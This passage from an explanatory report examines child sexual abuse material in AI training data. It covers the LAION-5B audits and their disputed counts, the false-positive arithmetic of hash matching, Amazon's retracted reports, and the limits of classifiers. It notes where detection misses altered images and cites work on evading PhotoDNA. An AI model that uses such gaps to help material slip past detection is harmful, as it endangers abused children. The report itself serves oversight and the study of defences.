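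Runway had removed one of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from its main host, Hugging Face, the day before, on 29 August 2024. People had downloaded it from there more than six million times in the previous month, according to Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". The AI safety researchers who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article had been asking Hugging Face and Runway about the model, and thought their questions had prompted the decision. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model. According to ABC News, one of the researchers, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, sent Runway an inquiry, and the model was gone within days. The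 timing favours the researchers' explanation, but Runway has not confirmed it.

The removal had a limited effect because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still available on another large model-sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. A spokesperson for that site told the researchers that it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

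Other users soon re-uploaded the model to Hugging Face as well. One copy was there by early September 2024 and, by Hugging Face's count, was still getting more than two million downloads a month in November 2025.

The cleaned dataset has far fewer users. The English part of the safe version, which LAION still offers behind the access form, had 1,781 monthly downloads in May 2026. LAION-400M has also returned under the Re-LAION name with the same kind of form, and its LAION page showed 2,577 monthly downloads in March 2026.

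## What hash matching misses and what it flags wrongly

Thiel called the total in his report a "significant undercount". According to IT World Canada, he gave four reasons: hash lists are incomplete, some images had gone offline, he had no access to the images LAION originally processed, and classifiers for unsafe content have limited accuracy.

Gaps in the hash lists are the hardest weakness to compensate for. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing reports of internet crimes against children, notes that hash systems cannot detect material nobody has hashed. Thorn's classifier identified unlisted images for the Stanford team, but only among the candidates the team gave it.

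Many altered copies of pictures on the hash lists probably went unnoticed too, because Thiel could check only a small fraction of the dataset with PhotoDNA and LAION's clean-up used only exact hashes.

Thiel mostly sampled records with high unsafe scores, and LAION's clean-up offers some support for that choice. LAION compared hashes across the whole dataset, and the overwhelming majority of its matches scored above 0.99. But Thiel also gave LAION hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95.

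About 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked were dead. If dead links had led to CSAM as often as live ones, every 100 finds among live links would mean about 43 more among dead ones. Thiel told Hendrix that the problem was probably at least 30 per cent bigger than what he had found, and perhaps 30 to 50 per cent. He also expected CSAM to disappear from the web faster than other pictures. If half of the CSAM links had died, the true number would be double the number of live ones. However, his comparison with NCMEC's exact hashes had already caught some images behind dead links, so his count needs a slightly smaller correction than the ones calculated here.

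His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he found. He gave no calculation and did not say whether he was multiplying the 1,008 validated instances or the 3,226 suspected ones, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 2,000 to about 16,000.

### LAION's upper bound

After its clean-up, LAION called the 2,236 links it had matched a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to the IWF and C3P, and said the result refuted claims of "many thousands".

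The bound applies only to the number of working links among LAION's matches. LAION subtracted the 1,008 links that outside bodies had validated for Stanford from the 2,236 matches, and estimated that about 1,228 were dead. But this treats every unvalidated link as dead, when some may have led to pictures that reviewers could not classify.

LAION also presented the bound as a limit on suspected CSAM links in the original LAION-5B. Its method cannot support this broader claim, because a search for exact copies of listed files gives no information about unlisted images or altered copies.

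The result depended heavily on which hash lists LAION used. According to LAION's figures, its upper bound would have been at most 1,147 links without the hashes Thiel supplied, and roughly half of the links it removed would have stayed in the dataset.

The lists also produced matches at very different rates. C3P's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, or about 81 per million, while the IWF's 2.2 million produced 18, or about 8 per million. LAION does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that C3P had verified images from the same dataset for Stanford a few months earlier and may have added them to its list. An earlier IWF list of 1.5 million hashes had produced 11 matches. The longer list added six, and a hashed web address produced one more. LAION did not name NCMEC, which holds another very large list, among its suppliers.

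The overlap between C3P's matches and Thiel's allows a rough estimate of how many CSAM links both missed. C3P's hashes matched about 36 per cent of the links that Thiel's matched. If they matched the same share of all CSAM links in the dataset, their 1,129 matches would imply a total of about 3,100. That estimate is too low if C3P had added Thiel's finds to its list, and too high if many of Thiel's hashes came from images that were not CSAM. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with LAION's ceiling of 2,236. The 3,226 suspected instances that 404 Media reported also exceed that ceiling, though outside organisations had not confirmed most of them.

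### False matches among a billion images

Even a very accurate method can produce mostly false matches when the images it looks for are rare. Suppose a collection of a billion images contains 1,000 that are on a hash list, and the method finds them all. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are on the list, then depends on how often an unrelated image matches by mistake.

| Unrelated images that match by mistake | False matches | Correct matches | Precision |
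|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the last row, the program handles 99.99 per cent of unrelated images correctly, yet 99 of every 100 images it flags are false matches.

Amazon had a similar result in 2025. It scans public web data for known CSAM before training its AI models, and that year it removed 1,098,047 suspected instances and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers then confirmed 4,376 of them, or 0.4 per cent, as CSAM, according to Amazon's April letter to US Senator Charles Grassley (Amazon, 2026). Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Most of the 1.1 million reports of potential CSAM in AI training data for 2025 were therefore false alarms. Amazon's transparency report lists 26,500 reports of confirmed CSAM across the whole company that year, so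 the AI scan produced about 98 per cent of the company's original reports but only about 17 per cent of the confirmed ones.

Amazon had chosen to accept many false matches. A spokesperson said that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. This is reasonable for cleaning training data, because a company with billions of images can do without a million harmless ones. But the resulting matches are a poor basis for sending reports to NCMEC before anyone has looked at the images.

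The letter does not name the hash Amazon used, so its 99.6 per cent share of false positives does not support definite conclusions about PhotoDNA, although the adjustable threshold suggests a perceptual hash. Amazon also has not published how many files it scanned, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often unrelated files matched. False matches may have been rare. If Amazon scanned ten billion files, for example, about one in 9,000 matched by mistake.

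Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable". She said they gave almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online, so NCMEC could not trace it or help get it removed. Amazon replied that it did not have those details because of how it sourced the data. It later sent NCMEC the web addresses it had for confirmed files, and told Grassley that it had added filters to reduce false positives.

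Many people also mistook Amazon's reports for a surge in AI-generated abuse images. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traced the misunderstanding to a single "Generative AI" box on the reporting form, which companies ticked for generated images, users' attempts to make them, and known CSAM in training data. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

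According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper's correction the next day mentioned attempts to generate images but still did not mention training data. Pfefferkorn's letter itself first described all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM, and a later update added that many were probably false. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only about a week earlier, and that Amazon's reports had not included the files or their hashes. *Position*, a 2026 paper on child safety in AI by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, repeats the misreading, citing more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the same six months.

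*From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller check that did use PhotoDNA. While building PixelProse, a dataset of images with detailed captions, Singla and colleagues ran about 6.2 million images from CommonPool, a web-scraped collection, through PhotoDNA and got 92 matches. They removed all 92 images but thought the matches were likely false positives, because Google's Gemini model, which blocks some content on child safety grounds, had not flagged them. The lack of a Gemini flag is weak evidence of a false positive, because Gemini does not compare images with a list of known CSAM. Singla and colleagues do not mention any review by an authorised body.

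If all 92 matches were false, about one unrelated image in 67,000 matched by mistake. At that rate, a billion images would produce some 15,000 false matches, while every 500,000 records that Stanford sent to Microsoft would produce only about seven. Thiel searched where CSAM was most likely, which limited the number of harmless images that could match by accident.

*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) shows that people can deliberately evade PhotoDNA or force false matches.

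### Audits with the images at hand

An auditor that holds the images and can legally view them avoids several of these problems. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection audited NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. Using image matching and manual review, it found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of these showed victims it described as identified or known.

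NudeNet contains the pictures themselves, so C3P did not have to deal with dead links, and its staff could check doubtful matches by eye. The collection was also small enough that even if one unrelated image in 10,000 matched by mistake, reviewers would have only about 70 false matches to remove.

Roughly one NudeNet image in 1,000 was known or suspected CSAM, compared with one suspected instance per 1.8 million LAION-5B records. But NudeNet's compilers gathered pictures partly from pornography sites, so its rate does not apply to general web data. C3P did not search for material it had not seen before, so its audit probably missed some CSAM.

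The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works C3P examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Some of the researchers had therefore probably stored CSAM on their own machines while working on tools to detect explicit content.

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have found and reported potential CSAM. Meta and Anthropic said that they search for it too, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. Outsiders cannot check how thoroughly these companies searched or how many of their matches were correct, because the companies keep the data private. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and that he could study this one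 only because its developers had been open about their training material.

A lawsuit filed in August 2026 shows how little outsiders can establish about private training data. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026), victims accuse xAI of training its Grok model on real CSAM. They argue that xAI's terms allow it to train on anything people post on X, so the model was probably trained on abuse images posted there. The allegation is based on inference, and xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. The plaintiffs say that images of the lead plaintiff have well-known hashes. Someone with access to the training files could use those hashes to check for exact copies without opening any images, but finding no matches would not rule out altered copies.

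Testing the finished model is a poor substitute. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for determining whether a model was trained on a particular image and found that they do not consistently give the high confidence and very low false positive rates that law enforcement would need. The methods work better on small models fine-tuned on a narrow set of pictures, but that is a different task from auditing a general image generator.

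### Classifiers and human reviewers

Classifiers can find abuse images that are not on any hash list, as Thorn's did in the Stanford audit, and demand for such checks is growing. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that some of the largest AI companies had sought to use its tools on their training data, though Amazon had not used them for its scan.

These classifiers are hard to evaluate. Kale and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, note that no standard CSAM test set exists because researchers are not allowed to access the material. Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF can give developers of detection tools limited, secure access, and some companies may be able to train classifiers on embeddings of CSAM found on their own platforms. Other researchers test their tools on legal substitutes. Mai and colleagues consider it an open problem whether good results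 on substitutes carry over to real abuse material.

New legislation has not yet solved this. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM, but the scheme was not yet operating when Mai and colleagues wrote. The United States had no equivalent. Permission to test a generator also would not necessarily cover testing a detector on real images.

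Researchers can lawfully test the simpler task of detecting children in ordinary pictures, but detectors make many mistakes even at this. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 automated methods that used images, captions or both. The best found about 94 per cent of the children. At that rate, it would miss about six million pictures in a collection with 100 million pictures of children. Finding a child in a picture is not evidence of abuse, so such a detector can help a developer remove whole categories of images but cannot count CSAM.

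Classifiers have the same base-rate problem as hashes. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless images would send reviewers about a million harmless images from a collection of a billion. Reviewing Amazon's 1,098,047 flags at ten seconds each would take about 3,050 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce the workload, but reviewers would never see the abuse images that scored below it.

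Human review also harms the people who do it. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure to CSAM. They say complete removal is difficult partly because of concern for moderators' wellbeing, imperfect detection and the scale of the data. They leave open whether removing 99.9 per cent of the CSAM from a training set would stop a model from learning to produce it.

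Reviewers also can't settle every case by looking at the image. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B contained many intimate pictures that had probably been shared without the subject's consent, and that a viewer might not know whether the person shown was an adult.
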